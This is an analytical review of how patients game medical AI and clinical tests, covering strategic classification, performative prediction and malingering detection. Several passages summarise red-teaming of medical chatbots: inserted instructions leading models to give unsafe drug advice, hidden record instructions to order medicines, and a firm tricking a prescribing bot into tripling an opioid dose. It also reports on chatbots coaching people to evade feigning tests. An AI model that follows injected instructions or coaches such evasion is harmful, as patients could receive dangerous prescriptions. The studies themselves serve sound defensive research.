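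The analogy also holds for borderline cases. Specialists often disagree about what a medical image shows. Finlayson and colleagues argued that attackers who altered only borderline images would be very hard to catch, because a reviewer couldn't say with confidence that the model's answer was wrong. A patient who exaggerates real back pain is hard to catch for the same reason, and so is a doctor who rounds a body mass index of 29.6 up to 30.

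### Where it breaks down

Most patients can't calculate an invisible change to a photograph. That might change, since Finlayson and colleagues thought modern software could fairly easily make their attack widely available. Even then, patients probably wouldn't use it, because they have easier attacks.

Researchers had often justified their work on adversarial examples by imagining a criminal who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a criminal who wants a crash could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works on every car. Likewise, someone who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a human guard would prefer a good disguise, which fools both, to specially patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable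 and, at the time, could not find a compelling example.

Medicine may offer a few cases in which someone has a reason to keep an alteration invisible. One is a dermatologist who alters pictures that an insurer might audit. But most applications to the weight-loss service never reach a doctor, so an applicant has nobody to hide an alteration from. If a doctor does look, a convincing photograph of somebody else will work better for the applicant than a subtly altered one of herself.

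Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Users of a phone app that recognises hot dogs found many of its mistakes this way, for fun and apparently without any technical knowledge. The skin classifier of 2018 misread about one unaltered picture in eight. If its errors were equally common among harmless moles and independent of one another, a patient who sent in pictures of ten harmless moles would have a 73% chance of getting at least one called malignant. Errors on one person's skin would be less independent in practice, but accuracy on honest cases still matters for security, and a defence that lowers it makes this kind of attack easier.

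Whether such a defence is worthwhile then depends on how many attackers there are. Let a and a′ be the accuracy of an ordinary and a hardened model on honest cases, and b and b′ their accuracy on attacked ones. If all errors count equally, the hardened model makes fewer of them once the share of attacked cases exceeds

(a − a′) / [(a − a′) + (b′ − b)]

Suppose hardening the mole classifier lowers its accuracy on honest photographs from 94% to 90% and raises it on attacked ones from 10% to 50%. The hardened model is more accurate overall if more than about 9% of photographs are attacks. If attackers then find a new method that lowers the hardened model's accuracy on attacked photographs to 20%, that threshold rises to 29%. Gilmer and colleagues report a threshold of 7.1% for one published defence, assuming attackers stick to the expected method. A threat model for a medical service should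 therefore estimate how many users will try to game it, as well as describing what they can do.

The analogy fails most seriously over what counts as an error. Let x be everything the system receives about a patient, t the truth about that patient, f(x) the model's answer and h(x) the answer of a perfect reader, who draws every correct conclusion that x allows. In an adversarial example, the perfect reader is still right and the model is wrong:

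h(x) = t, but f(x) ≠ h(x)

In a successful lie, the model agrees with the perfect reader and both are wrong:

f(x) = h(x), but h(x) ≠ t

Adversarial training can bring f closer to h, but even a perfect reader would accept a well-chosen false body weight or a photo of a stranger's melanoma, so only changing the input x could help in these cases.

Many lies are easier to detect than that. If the applicant's photograph plainly doesn't match her stated weight, a model that misses the mismatch has made an ordinary mistake. So the weight-loss service faces some false applications that a better model could catch and others that no model could. The experiments on altered images don't measure the proportion of each.

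### Language models bring the attack within reach

Chatbots make gaming medical AI much easier for patients, who can try to mislead them in plain words. Image models now have the same weakness because they also read text. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, did markedly worse on medical images when a misleading caption came with them. The paper also offers some evidence that training data can help. Models trained on a single dataset to resist misleading cues became more resistant in other medical specialties and with other types of image. A benchmark doesn't adapt to the model, however, so the result leaves open how these models would fare against an opponent who studies them and changes tactics.

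Lee and colleagues, whose study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, also compared how often inserted instructions succeeded at different levels of harm. They simulated 216 dialogues covering 12 scenarios, running each scenario three times per model with the insertion and three times without it. Five clinicians had sorted the scenarios by how much harm the unsafe advice could do. The attack succeeded in all 27 dialogues with moderate harm, in 42 of 45 (93.3%) with high harm and in 33 of 36 (91.7%) with extremely high harm. The paper's list of scenarios implies 36 dialogues at the high level and 45 at the extremely high level, so it may have swapped the last two results. In either case, the attack succeeded almost as often at the extremely high level as at the moderate level.

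The models did not always stick to their unsafe advice. Later in each dialogue, the simulated patient asked whether the treatment was safe, and afterwards the unsafe recommendation remained in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues. In the opioid scenarios, which are the closest to what a drug-seeking patient might want, the number of dialogues with unsafe recommendations fell from 33 of 36 to 18. The attack does not account for all 18, because 10 of the 36 opioid dialogues without an insertion also ended in mildly inappropriate advice.

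One result illustrates the attacker's advantage in moving second. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, refused to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy all three times. The researchers then refined their attack and tried it on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the company's later flagship model, which gave the recommendation in four of five attempts. Both the attack and the model changed between tests, so the results don't show which made the difference, though an attacker wouldn't need to know. Five attempts are also very few.

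Inserted text resembles an adversarial example more closely than a lie does. A doctor who found a command in the middle of a patient's letter would not follow it, so a model that does has misread its input. The resemblance is weaker when the inserted text is invented research, because a busy doctor might also believe a forged guideline, though the doctor could look it up.

The dialogues produced only text, but Chang and colleagues tested models that could also take actions. The models worked through 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, where some records contained a hidden instruction to order a medicine. The researchers wrote the instruction in two versions. Several smaller OpenAI models often followed both. GPT-5.1 was more resistant to one version but more affected by the other, and an attacker would use the version that worked. To attack a model this way, a patient would need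 to get her text into the record, for example in a document she supplies.

### The test of Doctronic's chatbot

In early 2026, Mindgard, a British firm that sells security testing for AI, tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, an American telehealth firm. Doctronic had just begun a pilot in Utah in which its AI handles prescription refills for people with chronic conditions.

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported in March that Mindgard, through conversation alone, got the chatbot to triple the usual dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid, to describe methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and to repeat false claims about vaccines. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, called such systems "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". Mindgard had told Doctronic about the problem on 23 January and received an automated message two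 days later that the matter was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws remained, and the company's support system closed the case again two days later.

Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, told Axios that all the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, regardless of what appears in a conversation or a generated note. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle added that the Utah system was "structurally different" and could only renew what a doctor had already prescribed. A researcher might persuade the chatbot to say it would do more, he said, but "that text doesn't authorize a prescription". Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, answered that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed.

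Both companies had a commercial interest in their version, but their main claims are compatible. Mindgard showed that users could control what the public chatbot said, but not that anyone could obtain a drug. If Doctronic's description is accurate, a rule outside the language model prevents a false OxyContin prescription, and no conversation can change that rule. Doctronic would then be following good security practice, but also conceding Mindgard's point that the model's own safeguards can't be trusted. The rule offers less protection for drugs that the system is allowed to renew. Pavelle acknowledged that people might try to get improper doses of those, but doubted there was much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol.

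Utah's regulator, the Office of AI Policy, took a similar position about three months into the pilot. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office accepted that the security test had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". It concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and reported no serious safety incidents. A security researcher would object that the office should have asked about users who have studied the system, since they are the ones who will cause trouble. A clinician still had to authorise every request at that stage, so the pilot had not yet tested what such users could get from the AI alone. Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every refill in July 2026, and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

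## The view that the problem is incentives and evidence

Pavelle's remark about statins is an argument about incentives. However easy it is to trick a system into renewing a drug, few people will bother if they have no use for the drug and can't sell it. Economists, and the computer scientists who borrow their methods, start from this kind of reasoning. They assume that the applicant with a body mass index of 24 wants a drug and will give whatever answers get it for her, if the drug is worth the trouble to her. They don't treat her as a random error in the data or as someone who wants to harm the model. The service should therefore predict how people will respond to a rule before adopting it.

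### Designing a rule for people who respond to it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this idea its standard form in machine learning. In its opening example, a school admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who learn this can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read. The number of books then stops predicting success, which fits Goodhart's law that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target.

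Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury moves first and publishes a classifier. The Contestant, whose true features are x, can present different features x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and being accepted is worth g to her. If the classifier would reject x, she looks for the cheapest x′ that it would accept, and switches to it if

c(x, x′) < g

The Jury wins when its decision about x′ is the correct decision for x. It should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded to it, even if another rule does better on the original training data. The Contestant picks whatever is best for herself, whereas the attacker in adversarial training tries to make the model fail. If she deserves to be accepted, her interests match the Jury's.

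Suppose that every applicant would accept up to 100 units of trouble to get the weight-loss drug, and that faking each point of body mass index takes 25 units. The trouble might include finding a convincing photograph and worrying about getting caught. With the threshold at 30, it is worth faking up to four points, so everyone above 26 can pass. If the service raises the threshold to 34, applicants whose true index is below 30 would have to fake more than four points, so they give up. But the new threshold also excludes honest patients between 30 and 34, who are entitled to the drug.

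In the basic model everyone is willing to lie, so a threshold of 34 always produces the correct decision. Patients between 30 and 34 exaggerate and get the drug they should have had anyway. A patient at 31 has to spend 75 to do so. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses the term "social burden" for this minimum effort by a qualified person. It would be odd for a medical service to publish a rule that works only if eligible patients lie.

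If some people won't lie, the higher threshold may do more harm than good. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each one-point band between 26 and 34, and 30% of them would lie to get the drug. With a threshold of 30, 120 ineligible people get the drug. With a threshold of 34, none do, but the service refuses 280 honest patients who are eligible. Thresholds in between don't help, because each extra point prevents 30 wrong approvals and causes 70 wrong refusals. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the service should raise its threshold only if more than half of applicants would lie.

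If image-editing software lowers the cost of faking to 1 per point, anyone can fake 100 points. The service would then need a threshold of 130 to keep out ineligible people, and almost no honest patient could meet it. A photograph of a heavy person could come from any applicant, so it would no longer be evidence of how much the applicant weighs, and the service would have no reason to keep asking for it.

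### A limit that more data can't remove

This last case is an example of a general limit. Let P(x) be the share of genuine applicants who submit the input x, where x stands for everything the service receives (the answers, the photographs, the time of day and so on). Let Q(x) be the share of fakers who submit the same input. The *total variation distance* between the two groups is half the sum of the differences over all possible inputs:

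TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if the two groups submit exactly the same mix of inputs, and 1 if they have no inputs in common. For any classifier whatever,

(share of genuine applicants accepted) − (share of fakers accepted) ≤ TV(P, Q)

To prove this, let a(x) be the probability that the classifier accepts x. The left-hand side is the sum of a(x) × [P(x) − Q(x)] over all inputs. This sum is largest when the classifier accepts every input that is more common among genuine applicants and rejects all the others, which leaves only the positive differences. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences have the same total size. The positive ones therefore add up to half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance.

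If the distance is 0, a service that accepts 90% of genuine applicants must also accept 90% of fakers. It could get the same result without a model by approving 90% of applications at random.

Suppose instead that 20% of fakers and 10% of genuine applicants state a weight that puts them just above the threshold, and that the two groups are otherwise identical. The distance is then 0.1. If the service rejects everyone just above the threshold, it accepts 90% of genuine applicants and 80% of fakers, and no classifier can achieve a bigger gap. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 of them fakers, it would accept 630 genuine applicants and 240 fakers. If it accepted no more than 5% of fakers, it could accept at most 15% of genuine applicants.

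Ten million labelled applications would let the service estimate the 10% and 20% shares very precisely, but the distance would still be 0.1. Better data help a model that hasn't reached the limit. The weight-loss model may well not have reached it, so the supporters of retraining could be right about a large part of the problem. But fakers can also choose their inputs. Once they learn that the service is suspicious of weights just above the threshold, they can enter a slightly higher number, and the distance falls towards 0.

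The service can overcome the limit by collecting new information. Adding an input to x never reduces the distance, and an input that is hard to fake can increase it greatly. Suppose the service asks applicants to be weighed at a pharmacy, and that 98% of genuine applicants would pass, while 4% of fakers would pass by sending a heavier friend. The distance is then at least 0.94, no matter how much the fakers lie on the form.

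The weigh-in works because it is much easier for eligible people than for everyone else. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains a general version of this condition. If the people who deserve more can also produce the evidence more easily, a decision-maker can in principle work out exactly what each person deserves, even though everyone is trying to look good. A test that is equally unpleasant for everyone doesn't meet this condition.

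The service could also reduce what patients gain by lying. If approval brought only a first month's supply, with a weigh-in before the next, it might be worth 20 instead of 100. If faking still reduced that gain by 25 per point, nobody more than 0.8 points below the threshold would benefit from it. But if faking reduced the gain by only 1 per point, patients up to 20 points below could still benefit, so a smaller reward can't make up for evidence that is so easy to invent.

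### Why retraining can settle on the wrong rule

Much medical evidence has some value even though patients can fake it. For example, a chatbot might ask about symptoms, calculate a severity score and grant days of sick leave in proportion to it. Some patients exaggerate more than others, but the score still partly reflects how ill they are. The service has to decide how much weight to give it.

The obvious method is to use the weight that fits the data best, and update it when the data change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out where this leads. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

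θ(next) = the θ that minimises E[ L(θ, z) ], with z drawn from D(θ(now))

where z is one case with its label, L is the loss and E is the average. In other words, the developers fit the next model to the data that people produced in response to the current one. If this gives them back the model they already had, the model is *stable*, and they have no reason to retrain any further.

A stable model is the best one for the data it causes, but a different model might cause better data. To find the best model overall, the developers would have to minimise

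E[ L(θ, z) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases. Perdomo and colleagues call this quantity the *performative risk*. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a model can be stable without having the lowest performative risk, and vice versa.

Frankel and Kartik show what the difference means for gaming. Applied to the chatbot, their model says that

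score = true severity + β × (skill at exaggerating)

where β is the weight that the service gives to the score. The more leave each extra point brings, the more people exaggerate. If everyone exaggerated equally, this would do no harm to accuracy, because the service could subtract the same amount from every score. The trouble is that people differ, so a mildly ill patient who is good at exaggerating gets the same score as a seriously ill one who isn't.

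Frankel and Kartik give an example in which a naive designer, who trained on honest data, uses a weight of 1. The stable weight is 0.7 and the best weight is about 0.6. The calculation is simple if skill at exaggerating has nothing to do with severity. Count the error from ignoring the score altogether, and giving everyone the same leave, as 1. The average squared error is then

(1 − β)² + kβ⁴

The first term is the loss from giving true severity too little weight, and the second is the loss from exaggeration. The constant k depends on how much people differ in skill, and the stable weight is 0.7 when k = 0.87.

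| Weight on the score | How the service arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | Trains once, on honest data | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | Retrains until nothing changes | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | Allows for people's response in advance | 0.27 |

If the service starts with a weight of 1 and keeps retraining, the weight moves to 0.53, 0.80, 0.64, 0.74 and eventually 0.70. Retraining removes most of the error in this example, as its supporters would expect, but only if the service learns after every round how ill people really were.

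Retraining can't produce the last improvement, from 0.7 to 0.6. At 0.7 the weight fits the current data as well as possible, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. But it immediately gives patients less reason to exaggerate, which makes their scores more informative. Frankel and Kartik conclude that a designer should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than seems justified.

Such a commitment is hard to keep. Once the service uses 0.6, people exaggerate less, and an analyst will find that a weight of about 0.75 fits the new data better. If the service retrains automatically, it will raise the weight without anyone having decided to abandon the policy. Competition makes the commitment even harder to keep. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same, and Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government may have to intervene.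 An online prescriber with many competitors would be in the same position.

Retraining may also never converge unless the loss function is well-behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges under those conditions. Under similar conditions, the model it settles on is also close to the best one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that retraining can quickly become unstable if people's response changes abruptly. In medicine, this could happen if a small change to a chatbot made some phrase work and thousands of people copied that phrase from the same web page.

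*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proposes instead that developers first model how people respond to different rules, then choose the rule that would do best if that model were correct. This avoids the long sequence of bad rules and responses, but requires developers to know something about people's behaviour in advance.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried this method on real people. Many Kenyans borrow from apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. The researchers weren't allowed to lend money, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

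The researchers first measured how hard it was to fake each kind of behaviour. In some weeks the app paid participants for one kind of action, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent, and the researchers recorded how much more often they did it. Participants responded strongly to payments for texts and much less to payments for calls. In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers estimate that an outgoing call is about 14 times as hard to fake as an outgoing text. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

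In the main test, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Half of the rules came from LASSO, a standard method that fits a simple formula to past data. The others came from a "strategy-robust" method that also accounted for the measured difficulty of changing each behavior. For income, the standard rule subtracted 0.395 cents for every text sent, because high earners send fewer texts. The robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents, because people can easily stop texting for a week. The weight on outgoing calls fell much less, from 0.625 cents to 0.542.

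Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the full formula and could try numbers on a calculator. Those who didn't see the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Among those who saw it, the typical error across all the rules was $4.93 with the standard method and $4.31 with the robust one. In the updated analysis, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), publishing the formula made the standard rules 23% less accurate and the robust rules 9.3% less accurate. The standard errors are about 6 and 4 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

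This is good evidence that a designer can predict gaming and reduce its effects without keeping the rule secret. As of 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other study that had tried such a rule on people with a real incentive to game it. But phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income between people, so there wasn't much accuracy to protect. For income alone, the robust method reduced the error only from $3.87 to $3.66, in a comparison based on fewer than 100 person-weeks for each rule.

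To look like someone who makes many calls, the participants also had to actually make them. An applicant for a weight-loss drug, by contrast, can type any weight she likes, and a large lie takes no more effort than a small one. A study from Indonesia that Björkegren and colleagues cite may be a closer comparison. It found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer. The robust method would give almost no weight to an answer this easy to change, and the designer would need other evidence to replace it.

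The researchers also simulated a designer who simply retrains. They chose a case in which the standard method fails badly, with a squared error of 0.27 when nobody manipulated their behaviour and 3,961 when people did. Retraining on the manipulated data reduced the error to 626 after one round, 4.4 after three and 1.96 after 1,000. The robust method reached 1.94 at the first attempt. In these retraining runs, the designer kept all the earlier data. When the designer retrained only on the latest round, the rule alternated indefinitely between giving the easily faked behaviour a high weight and a low one.

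### Training against people with known goals

Ehrenberg and colleagues use the same reasoning when they propose training models only against the mistakes that opponents want. They describe an opponent by a table u of how much she gains from each combination of true and predicted label. For the patient who wants a quick appointment, the entry is 1 where the model labels a harmless mole suspicious and 0 everywhere else.

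The developers may not know u exactly, so they choose a set U of plausible goals and train against the worst of them:

min over θ of max over u in U of E[ L(θ, x + δ(u), y) ]

As before, x is a photograph and y is its correct label. The term δ(u) is the permitted change to the photograph that best serves the goal u. The method is ordinary adversarial training if U contains every possible goal, and ordinary training without attacks if U is empty. Developers who fear they have guessed the goals wrongly can enlarge U, which somewhat reduces accuracy on honest photographs, or try to infer people's goals from past attacks.

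In 2024, Ehrenberg and colleagues used a small image classifier to measure how much the usual assumption, that an attacker gains from any mistake, exaggerates the danger. After ordinary adversarial training, the classifier labeled 45.5% of images correctly when the attacker gained from any mistake, and 69.9% on average when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label for each category. Real opponents with narrow aims may therefore do less damage than standard robustness tests suggest. Like ordinary adversarial training, though, the method can't help against an unaltered photograph of somebody else's melanoma.

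People who use the same system may also want opposite things. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of COVID-19 testing rules early in the pandemic. People with paid leave who could work from home wanted a test to find out whether they were infected. Some people on low incomes without paid leave preferred not to be tested, because a positive result might cost them their wages. The paper gives each person a number r, which is positive for those who want to be selected, negative for those who don't, and further from zero for those who care more. Standard strategic classification is the special case in which r is 1 for everyone. In the adversarial case, r is either 1 or −1, whichever makes the person want the wrong answer.

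A rule that accounts for only one of these groups may make things worse for the other. If a mental-health service gave less weight to severe answers because some patients exaggerate to get support, it would be more likely to overlook a patient who plays down suicidal thoughts. Even a moderate answer from her may mean that she is in danger.

### The objection that nobody knows patients' costs and aims

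All of these methods require information about people that a medical service probably doesn't have. Podimata (2025) surveys the field in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* and finds that researchers generally assume the designer knows what people gain from each outcome and how hard it is for them to change their features. Most also assume that people know the rule and respond to it optimally, and many treat everyone as alike. Podimata calls the assumption of full knowledge "far from the truth" and says it is often unrealistic to assume that everyone is alike.

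Patients are a difficult case because gaming the system is harder for some than for others. One person would feel terrible about lying to a doctor, while another does it without a second thought. Someone with a friend who has already got the drug can fake an application more easily than someone without one. Sundaram and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. They proved that if a given change is equally hard for everyone, people's conflicting aims don't increase the number of training examples needed. If the difficulty varies from person to person, their measure of how many examples are needed can become infinite, even with only two features.

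One reply is that rough estimates may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they expected to be only approximately right. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their model of the costs was substantially wrong. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a robust rule based on double the true costs had an error of 10.8, compared with 1.94 when the costs were correct and 3,961 for the standard method. Both results are encouraging about errors of this size, though a medical service might misjudge how costly gaming is for its patients by much more than a factor of two.

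Another reply is that designers can measure the costs of faking each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and local research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The predicted costs were too low, but they correlated with the measured ones at 0.75. In their 2026 appendix, the researchers also estimated costs by asking hypothetical questions. These estimates were far too high for the easiest behaviours and made all behaviours look about equally hard to fake. A rule for guessing income based on them would still have achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement over the standard rule, but a rule for guessing intelligence would have achieved none.

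The appendix also describes how to estimate costs when each person applies only once, and when people have already been gaming the system for some time. Both situations are common in medicine. But the designer still has to vary the rule at random and observe how people respond. The weight-loss service could set the threshold at 29 for some applicants and 31 for others, and measure how much the stated weights changed. Some ineligible patients would then get the drug and some eligible ones would not, for the sake of the experiment, and an ethics committee might well object. The experiment would be easier to justify for a service that only ranks people for appointments, because it could vary the value of an answer by a day or two.

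A designer could also learn while the system is in use. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) study a service that decides on one applicant at a time and learns after each decision whether it was right. A standard learning method, which keeps a list of candidate rules and discards those that the evidence contradicts, can go on making mistakes forever because it treats people's altered features as their true ones. Ahmadi and colleagues found a method that makes a limited number of mistakes if some rule on the list works perfectly once people have responded to it. The limit grows in proportion to the number of false versions of themselves that each person can present. The method still works if the designer's list of possible lies includes some that people can't actually tell.

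This could suit a form with a few multiple-choice questions. If each patient can choose among 20 false versions of her answers, any method that doesn't use randomness may have to make at least 19 mistakes in the worst case, which a large service could tolerate. A free conversation with a chatbot allows so many false stories that the guarantee is worth very little. The service would also have to find out the truth after each decision, which is also the difficulty with retraining.

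Some of this view's recommendations don't depend on knowing precisely what patients want or how hard it is for them to lie. The limit set by the total variation distance holds whatever patients want and however they feel about lying. The weight-loss service can tell without a survey that typing a false number takes almost no effort and that fooling a pharmacist standing next to a scale is harder. Precise estimates matter most for evidence that is moderately hard to fake, such as a symptom score from a long interview, because the service has to decide how much to rely on it.

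## The view that medicine already knows how to live with deceptive patients

Doctors have always had to rely on evidence that patients can fake. Back pain, low mood and dizziness often don't show up on a scan, and a doctor who believed only what she could verify would turn away many people who suffer from them. So doctors examine patients, read their records, see them again a month later and accept the errors that remain.

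People who start from clinical practice see no reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than family doctors, who aren't expected to withstand every possible lie before they may write a prescription. They would ask whether the AI, together with the checks around it, does more harm than the care people get now. That is why they are interested in Utah's comparison of its pilot with ordinary refills and in trials of how clinicians respond to patients' requests. They also point out that most patients are honest.

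### How common feigning is

The share of patients who feign symptoms depends heavily on the setting. *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* puts it at up to 8% of all medical and psychiatric cases but more than 20% in emergency departments. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* cites rates from about 5% in clinical samples to over 50% in forensic settings, where the examination serves a legal case. A systematic review, *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, found exaggeration in about a third of assessments, though it rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

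How often people exaggerate may also depend on the condition they claim to have. The same review cites a survey of 131 American neuropsychologists, whose impression was that 41% of claimants with mild head injuries exaggerated, compared with 2% of those with vascular dementia. The review's own data showed no difference between conditions, but most of the patients had either a mild head injury or chronic pain.

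In *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain*, Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,003 people, including students and professionals in medicine and forensic psychology. About a third said they had feigned symptoms at some time, and two-thirds knew someone who had. The rate in clinics could still be 5%, because a person who once faked a headache to get off work may have been honest at every appointment since. According to the paper on COVID-19 symptoms, sick leave is the most common motive, ahead of social security benefits and insurance claims.

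A chatbot that issues sick notes will therefore probably face more feigning than one that explains blood tests. The amount is harder to predict for the weight-loss service, because its applicants are patients but, like people claiming compensation, they all want the same answer.

Even a high rate of feigning doesn't always justify a strict rule. *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* cites studies in which 10% to 12% of adults admitted to hospital as suicidal later said they had been malingering. These patients took up scarce beds, but a hospital that turned away everyone who might be lying would also send home people in danger.

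### How psychologists test for it

When the stakes are high, psychologists use tests designed to detect feigning. In a *performance validity test*, they might show someone 50 pictures, then pair each one with a new one and ask which is familiar. A person who remembered nothing would guess, and get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or lower only about once in 300 attempts, so someone who scores that badly has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

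Many feigners don't go that far. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* lists weaker signs that examiners also count as failure, such as very poor scores on simple items or a pattern of errors that doesn't fit mild or moderate brain disease. It notes that critics object to calling these "effort" tests because faking a bad performance can take a lot of effort.

A *symptom validity test* checks what people report about themselves. The best-known examples are the validity scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire about personality and mental health. Some of these scales consist of symptoms that even seriously ill people seldom report. People who invent an illness don't know which symptoms are rare, so they tend to claim too many of them. According to *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*,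 checking for rare symptoms is the most successful way to detect a feigned mental disorder, and it usually separates feigners from patients by a wide margin.

Researchers often choose the pass mark by asking healthy volunteers to fake a condition and comparing them with people who have it. The volunteers have much less to gain than someone seeking a pension. Real cases are also less clear-cut, because a person can be ill and still exaggerate. A pilot study, *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, looks for ways to tell people who exaggerate a real disorder from those who invent symptoms.

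How reliable a failed test is depends on how common feigning is among the people tested. Suppose a test catches 80% of feigners and wrongly flags 4% of honest people. If half of 1,000 claimants are feigning, it flags 400 feigners and 20 honest people, so 95% of the flags are right. If 5% of 1,000 clinic patients are feigning, it flags 40 feigners and 38 honest people. A psychologist can follow up a flag with an interview and a look at the records. An online service with the same mix of patients as the clinic that automatically rejected everyone flagged would be wrong about nearly half of them.

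### Coaching, by people and by chatbots

These tests work less well on people who have prepared. The MMPI's advantage shrinks from large to moderate when researchers first teach the volunteers about the disorder, according to *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*. Teaching them which answers count as suspicious would presumably weaken the tests more, so publishers keep test items and scoring rules away from the public.

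Secrecy is more likely to work in a psychologist's office than on a website, although economists and security researchers tend to distrust it. A person usually takes the psychologist's test once, under supervision, and doesn't find out at the time which answers looked suspicious. The weight-loss service tells every applicant whether she was approved, and she can apply again. The service could add its own validity questions, but applicants would gradually learn how to answer them.

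Chatbots have made coaching easier to get. In *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, Fuermaier and Niesten (2025) randomly assigned 110 university students to three groups. One group of 42 acted as controls, and the other two pretended to have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which doctors prescribe stimulants. Before the assessment, 35 of the pretenders had received information about ADHD symptoms and 33 had received advice compiled from ChatGPT's answers. The group with ChatGPT's advice exaggerated less than the group with symptom information, both in the symptoms they reported and in how badly they did on cognitive tests, and the assessment detected fewer of them. The differences were small to medium. Fuermaier and Niesten recommend that researchers and clinicians take more care when they share example items and scoring methods.

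Two master's theses that Fuermaier supervised at Groningen give a more mixed picture. *Can ChatGPT Help Students Feign ADHD?* (Bigeng, 2025) compared 40 feigners coached by a chatbot with 42 who knew only the symptoms. A check for unlikely symptoms caught 7 of the coached feigners (17.5%) and 16 of the others (38.1%). A memory test for poor performance caught about 65% of each group. *The Role of AI-Consultation in Malingering Detection during ADHD Assessments* (Bensink, 2025) used two performance tests on 92 students. Feigners with a chatbot's advice were more cautious than those without it, but the tests still detected about three-quarters of each group and passed 96.7% of the honest students.

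The samples are small, but they suggest that a chatbot helps people more with questionnaires than with tasks they have to perform. That would be a problem for medical AI, which relies mostly on questions.

Coaching someone to fake psychosis may be harder. In *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025), three forensic psychiatrists graded ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 15 questions about mental illness and malingering, each asked five times. They rated 80% of the answers accurate and 14% partly accurate. The chatbot could describe and imitate single symptoms of schizophrenia, but it was weaker at combining them into a convincing patient. The researchers ran the test in February 2024 on a model that was already old, and they expected newer models to do better. They did not test whether the advice worked in a real assessment.

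### Athletes who underperform on purpose

Doctors had seen athletes game medical tests on a large scale before chatbots existed. At the start of the season, many athletes take ImPACT, a computerised test of memory, attention and reaction time. They take it again after a blow to the head, and a drop in the score is a reason to keep them off the field. An athlete who doesn't want to miss games can therefore "sandbag", as athletes call it, by doing badly on purpose the first time so that a later injury lowers the score less.

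Learning how the test is used is enough to give people the idea of gaming it. In *Navigating uncertainty*, an interview study about concussion, one parent described people who "low ball it on purpose". Another parent thought that explaining the process to young athletes would teach them to do this, although a doctor would ordinarily consider such an explanation good practice.

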